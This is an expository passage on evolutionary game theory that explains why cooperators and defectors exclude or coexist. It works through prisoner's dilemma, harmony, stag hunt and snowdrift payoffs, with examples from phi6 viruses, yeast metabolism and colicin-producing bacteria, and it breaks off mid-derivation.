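In one unit of time, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of the favored type to the other by e, or about 2.7. When cooperators fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 99², or 9,801. If defectors have a payoff advantage of 1, this takes ln 9,801 ≈ 9.2 time units.

| Time | Cooperators | Average payoff |
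|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.98 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 6.8 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 0.02 |

The decline is easy to miss at first because more than nine in ten individuals still cooperate after two time units, even though the ratio of cooperators to defectors has been shrinking at its full rate from the start. In a finite-population simulation in Hauert's *Well-mixed populations* (2004), cooperators also start at 99 percent and die out.

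The last column follows from the payoffs. A cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector 3x, so the population's average is 2x. This average falls to zero as the cooperators disappear, even though the higher-earning type is always the one that spreads. In the bank, by contrast, the average interest rate rises as the better-paid depositor's share grows.

The benefit b does not affect how fast cooperators decline. If a gift were worth 300 instead of 3, mutual cooperation would earn each partner 299, but cooperators would still take 9.2 time units to fall to 1 percent. When everyone meets at random, defectors receive gifts as often as cooperators do, so the benefit cancels out of the payoff difference and only the cost remains. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* (Segredo-Otero and Sanjuán, 2022) gives the same result for viruses that share a cell, with cooperators trailing cheaters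 by c at every mixture.

### Fixed effects leave no room for coexistence

Requejo-Martínez proves that the same thing happens in a much larger class of interactions. Suppose that each type changes its own payoff by a fixed amount and its partner's by another fixed amount, whoever the partner is, and that the two effects add up. Let a cooperator add u_C to itself and v_C to its partner, and a defector u_D to itself and v_D to its partner. Any of these numbers may be negative. The four payoffs are then

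R = u_C + v_C,  S = u_C + v_D,  T = u_D + v_C,  P = u_D + v_D.

Subtracting gives

g_C = S − P = u_C − u_D

g_D = T − R = u_D − u_C.

So g_D = −g_C. Game theorists call this equal gains from switching: an individual that changes from cooperating to defecting gains the same amount whatever its partner does. Stable coexistence and bistability both need g_C and g_D to have the same sign, which is impossible if one is the negative of the other. What remains is a prisoner's dilemma if cooperators do less for themselves than defectors do, a harmony game if they do more, and neutrality if the two are equal. (This assumes that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. If b were smaller than c in the donation game, cooperators would disappear just the same, but the population would be better off without them.)

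The effects on partners, v_C and v_D, drop out of both differences. They determine which type is called the cooperator but don't affect which type survives.

Requejo-Martínez offers the proof to help resolve an old dispute. Some biologists hold that the snowdrift game describes real interactions better than the prisoner's dilemma, but measurements in nature are seldom good enough to tell the two games apart. If an interaction is direct and its effects are fixed and additive, the snowdrift game can be ruled out without measurement, so the exclusion principle always holds for such interactions. Any exceptions must lie outside these conditions, and might be found where payoffs change with the supply of resources.

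A game is additive if R + P = S + T. The donation game is additive, since both sums are 2. The snowdrift game from the earlier table is not, with R + P = 3 and S + T = 6, because a driver's shovelling is worth much less if somebody else is also shovelling. The game with the prison sentences is not additive either, with R + P = −4 and S + T = −5, but it is still a prisoner's dilemma. Additivity therefore guarantees exclusion but is not necessary for it.

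The proof also shows that a "defector" can be an altruist. Suppose one type gives up 2 units of payoff to give its partner 5, and another gives up 1 to give 3. Both are altruists, since both make sacrifices that help others. Their payoffs are R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and the more generous type dies out at the same rate as the cooperators above. In what Requejo-Martínez calls the paradox of goodness, the most cooperative and least selfish individual in a population faces a prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, even if everyone else is an altruist too.

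### When cooperators take over

Now let cooperating bring a private return s to the cooperator, on top of what it gives to the partner. The payoffs become R = b − c + s, S = s − c, T = b and P = 0, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (s − c) x(1 − x).

With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 2, the payoffs are R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, which is a harmony game. The equation is the earlier one with its sign reversed, so defectors now die out as cooperators did before. Cooperators who start at 1 percent reach 99 percent after 9.2 time units, and the average payoff, now 4x, rises from 0.04 to 3.96. If s equals c, selection has no effect on the shares and only chance changes them, even though the population would earn three units more per head if everyone cooperated than if nobody did.

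Researchers who study cooperation write little about harmony games because cooperation in them is easy to explain. Requejo-Martínez compares these games to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since individuals who benefit themselves also benefit the population. Harmony games illustrate the exclusion principle as well as the prisoner's dilemma does, because the principle applies whether cooperators or defectors win.

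A private return often arises because cooperators get a share of what they produce. In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes to a common pot, the pot grows, and the whole group divides it equally. Suppose that a contribution of 1 grows to 3. In a group of two, the contributor gets back 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 0.75, a net loss of 0.25. The game is therefore a harmony game in the smaller group and a prisoner's dilemma in the larger one.

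Chao and Elena (2017), in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve from Prisoner's Dilemma*, find the same switch in a model of viruses that infect a cell together. Each virus divides its effort between copying its own genome and making proteins that all the viruses in the cell can use. New viruses require both in equal amounts, so an even split produces the most offspring for the group. In their simulations, viruses that infect cells alone or in pairs evolve to that split, and the payoffs for pairs are ordered as in a harmony game. With three or more viruses per cell, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and in groups of size m the share of effort each virus puts into copying its own genome evolves to 1 − 1/m, or nine tenths in groups of ten.

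### Cheating viruses

The biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao found a real prisoner's dilemma among viruses while studying whether sex speeds up adaptation. They worked with φ6, a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*. Several φ6 viruses can enter one bacterium and exchange parts of their genomes there, which is a form of sex.

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024), a review that Turner co-wrote, describes the design. Six populations evolved for 250 virus generations, three with five viruses for every bacterium and three with one virus for every 500 bacteria. If viruses land on bacteria at random, about 96 percent of cells in the crowded populations receive two or more viruses, compared with about one in a thousand infected cells in the sparse populations. Each round began in liquid, where the viruses attached to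 their hosts. Turner and Chao then spread the infected cells over a layer of fresh bacteria, let the viruses multiply, and collected some of the offspring for the next round.

The sparse populations improved in both crowded and sparse conditions. The crowded populations improved only in crowded conditions and performed poorly when each virus had a cell to itself. Sex alone did not explain this difference. Turner and Chao concluded that sharing cells had favoured viruses that exploit others in the same cell, which Turner described in Science News' *Generous Players* as "cheaters, who exploit the viruses doing the heavy lifting".

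Dennehy and Turner (2004), in *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, found that a cheater infecting a cell alone produces fewer offspring than the ancestral virus. It also takes longer to release them, so faster release doesn't make up for the smaller number. How the cheater benefits from sharing a cell with other viruses is less clear. It may get its genome into the shared protein shells ahead of its rivals', but Singhal and colleagues report that nobody has yet confirmed this.

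To measure the payoffs, Turner and Chao competed one cheater, φH2, against the ancestor at five viruses per cell, using five starting mixtures ranging from 10 to 90 percent cheaters. They defined fitness as the factor by which the ratio of cheaters to ancestors grew in one round. The cheater's fitness declined steadily as cheaters became more common. They fitted a straight line to the results and extrapolated it to both extremes, which gave the cheater a relative fitness of 1.99 when almost all the other viruses were ancestors and 1.28 when almost all were cheaters.

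The line compares the two types with each other, so it can't show whether a population of cheaters does worse than a population of ancestors. To test this, Turner and Chao let each type attach to its own batch of bacteria and then mixed the batches, so that no cell contained both. The cheater's fitness was 0.83 of the ancestor's (standard error 0.05). With R set at 1, T is 1.99, P is 0.83, and S is 0.83/1.28, or about 0.65.

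| | Sharing cells with ancestors | Sharing cells with cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor (cooperator) | 1 | 0.65 |
| Cheater φH2 (defector) | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but they are not additive, since R + P is 1.83 and S + T is 2.64. The effects don't multiply either, even though viruses grow by multiplication, because R × P is 0.83 and S × T is 1.29. Switching to cheating gains 0.99 among ancestors and only 0.18 among cheaters, presumably because cheaters leave each other less to steal.

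The proof from fixed effects therefore does not cover φ6, and the prediction of exclusion rests on the measured signs: g_C is negative (−0.18) and g_D is positive (0.99). By these payoffs, cheaters should rise from 1 to 10 percent in fewer than four rounds but need nearly nine to push the ancestor from 10 percent down to 1. The cheater's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common. Coexistence requires this negative frequency dependence, but the two types still cannot coexist because the advantage never reaches zero. The margin is not large. If the cheater's relative fitness when common had been 0.9 instead of 1.28, the same calculation would have given a snowdrift game.

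The takeover itself is an inference, because each competition lasted one round and the figures for the two ends come from extending a line beyond the mixtures that Turner and Chao tested. Their case is still fairly strong, since the cheater outgrew the ancestor at all five mixtures, and a second cheater, from a different population, did so at all seven of its mixtures. The evolving populations provide more direct but messier evidence. According to *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, cheaters seemed to dominate the crowded populations after 200 generations, but by generation 300 viruses from crowded and sparse populations were equally fit in both conditions. The replicator equation covers only the types present at the start, but a virus population keeps producing new ones.

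*Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) objects to the choice of game because a prisoner's dilemma has two players and two options, whereas five or so viruses share a cell and each can contribute more or less. The paper fits a model of group interaction with graded cooperation to Turner and Chao's data. Its criticism is reasonable if the table is meant to describe what happens inside a cell. It weakens the prediction of exclusion less, because the measured advantage already averages over all the groups that chance produced.

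In a follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve under clonal conditions, where viruses share a cell only with their own kin and cheating brings no advantage. They then measured the payoffs of the resulting cooperators against cheaters, which predicted stable coexistence. The new cooperators did well enough among cheaters to invade them, so S had risen above P and the game had changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game.

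Cheaters can also become too dependent on cooperators to take over. Some viruses lose essential genes and can multiply only with the help of a complete virus. If these cheaters share a cell only with each other, they leave no offspring, so P is zero and any complete virus among them does better. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020), in *Social Bacteriophages*, therefore argue that these viruses are not in a prisoner's dilemma with their helpers, and contrast them with the φ6 cheaters, which can still reproduce alone.

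### Relatives, repeated meetings and neighbours

Cooperation is common in nature, and biologists have found many ways for it to survive in a prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert argue that in all of them, cooperators receive acts of cooperation more often than they would if everyone met at random. Biologists call this positive assortment. It is compatible with the exclusion result because that result assumes random meetings and individuals that treat every partner alike.

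Relatedness is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that in a fraction r of encounters an individual meets its own type for certain, for example because relatives stay together, and that the rest are random. In the donation game, a cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r at every mixture, so cooperators collect br more in gifts than defectors do and pay c for it:

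dx/dt = (br − c) x(1 − x).

Cooperators spread if r is greater than c/b, a condition called Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had anticipated it when he remarked, as Requejo-Martínez recalls, that he would not risk his life for one drowning brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At r = 1/2, the value for full siblings, cooperators rise from 1 to 99 percent in about 18 time units. At r = 1/4, the value for half-siblings, they fall from 99 to 1 percent in about 37. Like the private return s, assortment (the term br) can make cooperators win, but the losing type still disappears, so the two types do not coexist in this model.

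The other assumption, that behaviour is unconditional, can fail when partners meet repeatedly. The best-known conditional strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose two partners play another round with probability 0.9 after each one, which makes ten rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players earn 2 each per round, or 20 each in all. Against a constant defector, Tit for Tat loses 1 in the first round and then stops cooperating, so the defector earns 3 in total. Two defectors earn nothing. Over the whole series, the payoffs are R = 20, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/18. Defectors die out if more than about 6 percent of the population plays Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat dies out if fewer do.

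Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma with additive effects. Over the whole series, however, a strategy's effect on its partner depends on who the partner is, so the proof does not apply. Larger sets of strategies complicate matters further. Doebeli and Hauert note that Tit for Tat does badly when players make mistakes, because one mistake can set off a long run of retaliation, and that a strategy that forgives some defections eventually does better.

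In models of spatial structure, individuals occupy the sites of a grid, play only with their neighbours, and leave offspring nearby. Cooperators form clusters, and those inside a cluster gain enough from each other to make up for losses to defectors at its edge. For some values of b and c, cooperators persist even though the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The width of that range depends on the rules by which one generation replaces another. Doebeli and Hauert consider the main result robust.

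Spatial structure matters for viruses too, because an infection usually spreads outwards from one cell. Segredo-Otero and Sanjuán describe experiments with vesicular stomatitis virus, which stops infected cells from releasing interferon, a signal that triggers antiviral defences in neighbouring cells. Blocking the signal lowers the fitness of the virus that does it but helps any other virus nearby. The blocking virus did far better than a mutant that left the signal intact when their infections spread from separate starting points, but this advantage disappeared when the two viruses were mixed together.

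## Fast and thrifty users of one food supply: the stag hunt

A cell can help its neighbours without giving them anything, by eating slowly and leaving them more food. How much each neighbour gains depends on how fast it eats. Because the effects of eating slowly are not fixed, the proof that only prisoner's dilemmas and harmony games are possible does not apply, and the game can also be a stag hunt.

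### Speed against yield

Yeast can get energy from sugar in two ways. Fermentation turns the sugar into alcohol and yields 2 molecules of ATP, the compound that cells use for energy, per molecule of glucose. Respiration uses oxygen to break the sugar down completely and yields about 18 in baker's yeast, according to *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* (Pfeiffer and Morley, 2014). The Crabtree effect is the puzzling tendency of some yeasts, including baker's yeast, to ferment sugar even when they have all the oxygen they need.

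Pfeiffer and Morley think the reason is speed. Respiration takes many enzymes and a lot of membrane, which limits how fast a cell can respire sugar. When sugar arrives faster than that, the cell can leave the surplus alone or ferment it. Fermenting it makes more ATP per minute but less per gram of sugar. In baker's yeast, a gram of glucose makes about half a gram of new cells under pure respiration, and less than 0.2 grams once fermentation starts.

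Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, described the slow, high-yield use of food as a form of cooperation. The thrifty cell is the cooperator because any cell does better sharing its food with a thrifty neighbour than with a fast one.

This labelling depends on why yeasts make alcohol. A rival explanation is that they ferment to poison their competitors with alcohol, which they consume later. Fermenters would then produce something that benefits every alcohol-tolerant cell nearby, and a respiring cell among them would be the cheat. Pfeiffer and Morley find this less likely, because baker's yeast begins to ferment at sugar levels too low for the alcohol to become toxic, and they know of no case in which yeast kept without competitors has lost the trait. They also admit that the speed explanation lacks direct experimental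 evidence in yeast.

*An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* (Gudelj, Weitz and colleagues, 2010) gives a physical reason to expect the trade-off in general. The more of a reaction's energy a cell captures, the less remains to drive the reaction forward. But this is a limit, and many organisms may fall somewhat short of it. In *Escherichia coli* that had evolved on glucose for 20,000 generations, growth rate and yield were positively correlated overall.

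### Two eaters, two portions

Requejo-Martínez modeled the trade-off as a game. Suppose that a thrifty user takes τ times as long as a fast user to finish a portion of food and produces ν times as many offspring from it. The trade-off requires ν > 1, so that the thrifty user produces more offspring per portion, and τ > ν, so that the fast user produces more offspring per hour.

Now let two individuals share two portions. If they are alike, each eats one portion. Two thrifty users then leave ν offspring each and two fast users leave 1 each, taking the fast user's output from one portion as the unit. If they differ, the fast user eats τ times as quickly, so it gets τ/(1 + τ) of the food and the thrifty user gets 1/(1 + τ). Multiplying by the two portions and by each type's yield gives the payoffs:

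R = ν,  S = 2ν/(1 + τ),  T = 2τ/(1 + τ),  P = 1.

With τ = 2, a thrifty user might take two hours to eat a portion that a fast user finishes in one hour. If they share two portions, the food lasts 80 minutes, and the fast user eats one and a third portions while the thrifty user eats two thirds of a portion. The effect on the population then depends on the yield.

| ν (with τ = 2) | R | S | T | P | Game | Outcome |
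|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Fast users take over |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1 | Stag hunt | The type that starts with more than half takes over |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1 | Harmony game | Thrifty users take over |

In every row T is larger than S, so the fast user in a mixed pair always has more offspring than its thrifty partner. Thrifty users can still win because selection depends on average offspring across all pairs, and thrifty users waste little when they meet each other.

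The boundaries between the games follow from the advantages when rare:

g_C = S − P = (2ν − 1 − τ)/(1 + τ)

g_D = T − R = [2τ − ν(1 + τ)]/(1 + τ).

A rare thrifty user can invade if ν is greater than (1 + τ)/2, and a rare fast user can invade if ν is less than 2τ/(1 + τ). For τ = 2 these limits are 3/2 and 4/3. Below 4/3 only fast users can invade, above 3/2 only thrifty users can, and in between neither can. (One sentence in Requejo-Martínez's text has the thrifty users dying out when ν is large. This is a slip, since his payoffs and the caption of his figure both make the fast users the losers.)

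A snowdrift game would need both invasions to succeed, so ν would have to lie above (1 + τ)/2 and below 2τ/(1 + τ) at once. That is possible only if

(1 + τ)² < 4τ, or (τ − 1)² < 0,

and no square is negative. Stable coexistence is therefore impossible in this model, whatever the speeds and yields.

The game cannot be a snowdrift game, which requires T > R and S > P, and therefore S + T > R + P. In a mixed pair, the wasteful fast eater gets more than half of the food, so the pair leaves fewer offspring in total than the average of a thrifty pair and a fast pair. This means that S + T < R + P. The two sums are equal only if ν = 1, when the thrifty type is no longer thrifty. The payoffs are then additive and the stag hunt disappears.

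For a given τ, the game is a stag hunt for a fraction (τ − 1)/[2(τ + 1)] of the possible values of ν. This is one sixth for τ = 2 and only 2.4 percent for τ = 1.1. Requejo-Martínez concludes that stag hunts hardly matter in practice, since most mutations change an organism only a little. He is probably right about gradual changes in appetite. But the fraction rises to 41 percent for τ = 10, and some differences between microbes arise all at once, when a microbe loses a whole set of transport proteins or gains a small ring of DNA carrying toxin genes.

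### Incumbents and newcomers

At ν = 1.4, g_C and g_D are both −1/15, so the threshold is exactly one half. If thrifty users start with 51 percent of the population, they reach 99 percent after about 165 time units, and the population ends up leaving almost 1.4 offspring per portion. If they start with 49 percent of an otherwise identical population, they fall to 1 percent in the same time, and the population ends up leaving little more than 1 offspring per portion.

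Exclusion happens in both cases, but which type wins depends on history, as it may have in some of Park's beetle cultures. A newcomer always starts out too rare to spread. A single thrifty mutant among fast users meets only fast users and dies out, even though everyone would leave more offspring if its kind took over. The incumbent type is therefore safe unless mutation or immigration keeps adding to its rivals.

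### Bacteria that poison their competitors

The clearest measured case of such a threshold involves killing competitors for food rather than restraint in eating it. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes for colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*, and for immunity to it. A cell has to burst to release the toxin. *Evolution and Stability of Altruist Strategies in Microbial Games* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2012) calls this a "suicide bomber" game and reports that only 1 to 5 percent of the cells that carry the toxin genes use them. The survivors eat the food that the victims would have eaten. Without victims, carrying the genes makes producers grow more slowly than sensitive cells.

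In 1981 Lin Chao, who later studied the φ6 viruses, and Bruce Levin let toxin-producing bacteria compete with sensitive ones in stirred liquid. The producers took over only if they started above a certain share of the population. A few producers release too little toxin to do much harm, and the food they free goes to everyone in the flask, so making toxin puts them at a disadvantage and brings them almost no benefit. Once producers are common, few sensitive cells escape the toxin.

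Durrett and Levin (1997), in *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations*, analysed the contest with a pair of equations (this Levin is Simon, not Bruce). In their example, sensitive cells have a birth rate of 4 and producers one of 3, births slow down as the habitat fills, and both types die at a rate of 1. The toxin kills sensitive cells at an additional rate of 3 times the density of producers. On their own, sensitive cells fill three quarters of the habitat, and a few producers arriving there have a growth rate of

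3 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/4.

Producers on their own fill two thirds, and a few sensitive cells arriving there have a growth rate of

4 × 1/3 − 1 − 3 × 2/3 = −5/3.

Neither toxin producers nor sensitive cells can invade a population of the other. The two types balance when producers fill one ninth of the habitat and sensitive cells fill five ninths, so one cell in six is a producer, but this balance is unstable. If the toxin is only a third as strong, they balance when one cell in two is a producer. A stronger toxin therefore lowers the share of producers needed to start a takeover.

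Adami and colleagues express the same contest as payoffs. Sensitive cells are the cooperators, since they are the better type to meet. They receive a payoff of 1 from each other and 0 from a producer. If carrying the colicin genes reduces a producer's payoff by a total of 0.15, a producer receives 0.85 among its own kind and 0.85 plus some benefit ε among sensitive cells. When ε is zero, producers need more than 15 percent of the population to win, and when ε is 0.13, they need only a little more than 2 percent. When ε is above 0.15, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and producers win from any starting share.

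The threshold also varied between strains in later measurements. Ghazaryan, Giladi and Gillor (2019), in *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions in Escherichia coli*, mixed three colicin producers with sensitive bacteria that glow green, at starting shares from one half down to one in a million, and recorded when the glow stopped increasing. The weakest producer had to start above 2 percent of the population to hold back the sensitive bacteria, while a strain that made six times as much colicin did so from 0.5 percent. The true tipping points are probably lower, because these figures reflect only harm visible within hours. In a separate 24-hour contest, even the weakest producer outgrew sensitive cells when it started at about 1 percent.

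Starting numbers matter much less when bacteria stay in one place. In soft agar, a toxin producer clears a space around itself, and its own descendants get the food there. When Durrett and Levin put their two types on a grid where cells affect only their neighbours, producers with the stronger toxin won even though they began on 1 percent of the sites and sensitive cells on 50 percent. With the weaker toxin, sensitive cells won from a low start. The two types still did not coexist indefinitely, but the better competitor now won whatever its starting share. Durrett and Levin note that the evidence for this is mostly from simulations. When they added a third strain that was immune but made less toxin, all three persisted on the grid for as long as the simulation ran, whereas under complete mixing one strain always drove out the others.

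### One flask and a clock

The rate–yield model assumes that food comes in separate portions, each shared by two individuals. In a flask of yeast, however, millions of cells draw on the same sugar, which changes the result.

In a group of any size, each fast user takes τ times as much food as each thrifty user and makes 1/ν as many offspring per unit of food, so it leaves τ/ν times as many offspring, a ratio that is always greater than 1. Thrifty users can win only because some groups contain more of them than others and waste less food. Larger groups are more alike, which weakens this effect. With τ = 2 and ν = 1.4, pairs play a stag hunt, but three eaters sharing three portions play a prisoner's dilemma. A fast user with two thrifty partners leaves 1.5 offspring, while a thrifty user in its place would leave 1.4. With two fast partners, a fast user leaves 1 and a thrifty user 0.84. If the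 entire population shares one supply, fast users win from every starting mixture.

Amado, Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model*, found the same contrast in simulations that track the food directly. Thrifty cells could invade under a wider range of conditions in populations made up of groups that grow and split than in well-mixed ones. The researchers also object to using games with constant payoffs in this area, because such games treat the interactions among cells as linear.

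Another question is what to count. The payoffs above are offspring per batch of food, so a pair of thrifty users gets full credit for its offspring however long it takes to produce them. Suppose instead that every pair receives two new portions the moment it has finished the old ones. The number that matters is then offspring per unit of time. Two thrifty users need time τ for their portions, two fast users need time 1, and a mixed pair needs 2τ/(1 + τ). Dividing each payoff by its time gives

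R = S = ν/τ,  T = P = 1.

A user's growth rate no longer depends on its partner. As in Hardin's bank, each type grows at a fixed rate, 0.7 for thrifty users and 1 for fast users in the example, so fast users always win. The dilemma also disappears, because restraint has no value if food never runs out, and a population of fast users now multiplies faster than a population of thrifty ones.

So offspring per batch is the right payoff only if finishing early brings no advantage because everyone has to wait for the next batch. In industrial fermenters, growing faster is often a large advantage. Goel, Wortel and colleagues (2012) note in *Metabolic shifts* that the fastest-growing strain in a fermenter produces the most offspring and is therefore likely to take over most of the population, even though companies would prefer a high yield.

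Which way of living is faster depends on the food supply, however. Fermentation adds to a cell's growth only when there is more sugar than the cell can respire. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* reports experiments in which microbes evolved in vessels with a slow, steady inflow of fresh medium. The microbes shifted from mixed metabolism to pure respiration, and their yield rose. When food is that scarce, the condition τ > ν presumably fails, and the thrifty way of living is also the faster one.

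### Respiring and fermenting yeast together

The argument so far implies that fermenting yeast cells will replace respiring ones in a well-mixed flask with plenty of sugar. Amado and colleagues report that earlier studies of uniform environments reached the same conclusion. MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, tested it with two strains of baker's yeast that differed only in the genes controlling how the cell uses glucose. One strain took up sugar quickly and fermented much of it. The other lacked some of the proteins that carry sugar into the cell, so it took up sugar slowly and respired.

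The researchers found both exclusion and coexistence, depending on how the environment was structured in space and time. The two types could coexist, even in a well-mixed population, in seasonal culture, where sugar arrives in batches and runs out before the next one. Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless* describes the researchers' surprise that the fast strain did not exclude the thrifty one.

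The assumption of fixed speeds and yields failed. The fast strain takes in sugar more quickly than it can process it, so toxic, half-digested compounds build up inside the cell and reduce the energy it gets from its food. Gudelj and colleagues describe the model that accompanied the experiments. It reduces the cell to three reactions, takes the rate of ATP production as fitness and treats one intermediate compound as toxic. Its quantitative predictions agreed with the data. The trade-off between speed and yield emerged from the chemistry without being built into the model, and it changed with the environment, so τ and ν are not constants of a strain.

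Poisoning lets both types survive only if it harms fast users more as they become more common. With τ = 2 and ν = 1.4, a fast user in a shared flask leaves 1.43 offspring for each one that a thrifty user leaves. A constant loss of 20 percent would reduce this to 1.14, and fast users would still take over. A constant loss of 40 percent would reduce it to 0.86, and they would die out. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the percentage lost is half the fast users' share of the population. At a share of 60 percent they lose 30 percent of their offspring, which brings 1.43 down to 1. If their share rises further they leave fewer offspring than thrifty users, and if it drops they leave more, so the mixture is stable. *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* (2008), a review of such experiments, attributes coexistence in well-mixed populations to this kind of feedback, called negative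 frequency dependence, which arises because the biochemical harm from fast metabolism depends on density.

A defender of the exclusion principle can say that the two strains were not complete competitors, since one suffers from abundant sugar in a way that the other does not. If coexistence were the only evidence for this difference, the reply would be circular in the way Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart complained about. But a biochemical mechanism explains the difference, and a model based on that mechanism made numerical predictions that could have been wrong.

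Other yeasts also cast doubt on fixed types. In *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Spor, Wang and colleagues (2008) grew twelve strains from bakeries, breweries and wineries at three levels of glucose. Slow eaters, the ants, formed large populations of small cells, and fast eaters, the grasshoppers, formed smaller populations of big cells. Four of the strains were grasshoppers in 1 percent glucose and ants in 15 percent. The rate at which a strain consumed glucose did not correlate with how fast it multiplied, whereas in the rate–yield model fast eaters always multiply faster.

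Wasteful eating can also create a second food supply from its leftovers. Gudelj, Kinnersley and colleagues (2016), in *Stability of Cross-Feeding Polymorphisms in Microbial Communities*, modelled two strains of *E. coli* that descend from a single cell. One is best at taking up glucose but digests it incompletely and releases acetate, and the other specializes in acetate. Both can eat both foods. In experiments, the two had persisted together for 30 generations, although the researchers supplied only glucose.

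The model's long-run prediction depends on the glucose supply. When glucose is very scarce, only the glucose specialist survives. At intermediate levels, either strain can exclude the other, as in a stag hunt. At high levels, lasting coexistence becomes a third possible outcome. In one pair of simulations, acetate specialists that started as 0.33 percent of the population established themselves beside the glucose specialist, while those that started as 0.32 percent disappeared. A game between two types with four fixed payoffs cannot behave like this, because its payoff gap is a straight line in x and crosses zero at most once. It can have a threshold or a stable mixture, but not both. This sensitivity to starting proportions might explain why, in a similar experiment with twelve *E. coli* populations, six evolved strains that fed on each other's waste and six did not.

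## Yeast that share sugar: the snowdrift game

Baker's yeast grows best on sucrose, or table sugar, when an enzyme first splits it into simpler sugars. Most strains make this enzyme, and the others live largely on simple sugar that escapes from their neighbours. A cell that makes the enzyme gets some of the benefit itself, like a driver who clears a snowdrift from a blocked road, so biologists have used the snowdrift game to describe the competition between the two kinds of strain.

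### Splitting the work

In the version that Doebeli and Hauert use, getting home is worth b to each driver and clearing the road costs c in total. A driver who shovels alone pays the whole cost, and two who shovel together pay half each. The payoffs are

R = b − c/2,  S = b − c,  T = b,  P = 0,

which gives g_C = b − c and g_D = c/2.

With b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. A rare cooperator meets only defectors and earns 1, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. A rare defector meets only cooperators and earns 3, while they earn 2 from one another. Each type has an advantage of 1 when rare, and the replicator equation becomes

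dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The bracket is positive below one half and negative above it, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. A population that starts with 1 percent cooperators reaches 49 percent after 11 time units, and one that starts with 99 percent falls to 51 percent in the same time.

For other values, the stable share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c). Easier work raises this share, to 80 percent if c falls to 1. If c rises above b, clearing the road alone is no longer worth it, S drops below P, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody shovels.

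At the half-and-half mixture everyone earns 1.5 on average, though in a population of only cooperators each would earn 2. Hauert therefore sees the same paradox here as in the prisoner's dilemma. The loss comes entirely from pairs of defectors. A mixed pair earns 4 in total, the same as two cooperators, because the road needs clearing only once.

Hauert also points out that x can be the probability that each individual cooperates, rather than the fraction of individuals who are cooperators. A population of identical drivers who each shovel half the time has the same average behaviour as one split evenly between shovellers and idlers, so two behaviours can persist without two types. But Sasaki and Okada (2015) found in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* that cooperators and cheaters often merge into one type when individuals can adjust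 how much they contribute.

### One percent of the sugar

Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested the game on yeast in 2009. The enzyme invertase sits just outside the cell membrane and splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. Allen and Nowak (2013) report in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* that a producing cell captures only about 1 percent of these sugars, while the other 99 percent diffuse away to whichever cells they reach first. About a tenth of yeast strains make no invertase, Meadows (2010) notes in *The Upside of Slackers*. Gore and his colleagues made their own non-producers by deleting SUC2, the gene for the enzyme.

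The researchers also needed a way to vary how much of a burden cooperation placed on the producing strain. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* (Rodríguez Amor and Dal Bello, 2019) explains that this strain could not make histidine, an amino acid, and had to take it from the medium. By supplying less histidine, the researchers could handicap the producers as if making invertase had become more of a burden.

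Both strains persisted in most of the mixed cultures. The final share of producers did not depend on the starting share, so the coexistence was stable. Producers excluded non-producers when the producers' costs were low enough, and died out when those costs were high. Adding glucose to the medium also lowered the producers' share and eventually eliminated them.

### A curved return

Whether it matters that a producer keeps only 1 percent of its sugar depends on how growth responds to sugar. Suppose each producer releases one unit of simple sugar and keeps a fraction k of it, while the rest spreads evenly over the whole population. If producers make up a fraction x of the population, every cell receives (1 − k)x from the common pool, and each producer has k more.

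If growth were proportional to sugar, a producer would gain k and lose c in every mixture, for an advantage of k − c. The gains from switching would be equal, as with the private return in the earlier harmony game, so one type would always exclude the other. With k at 0.01, producers would survive only if making invertase reduced a cell's growth by less than 1 percent.

Now suppose that growth rises with the square root of sugar, so that the first traces are worth far more than later additions. The real curve for yeast is different, but the square root keeps the arithmetic simple. A producer's advantage is then

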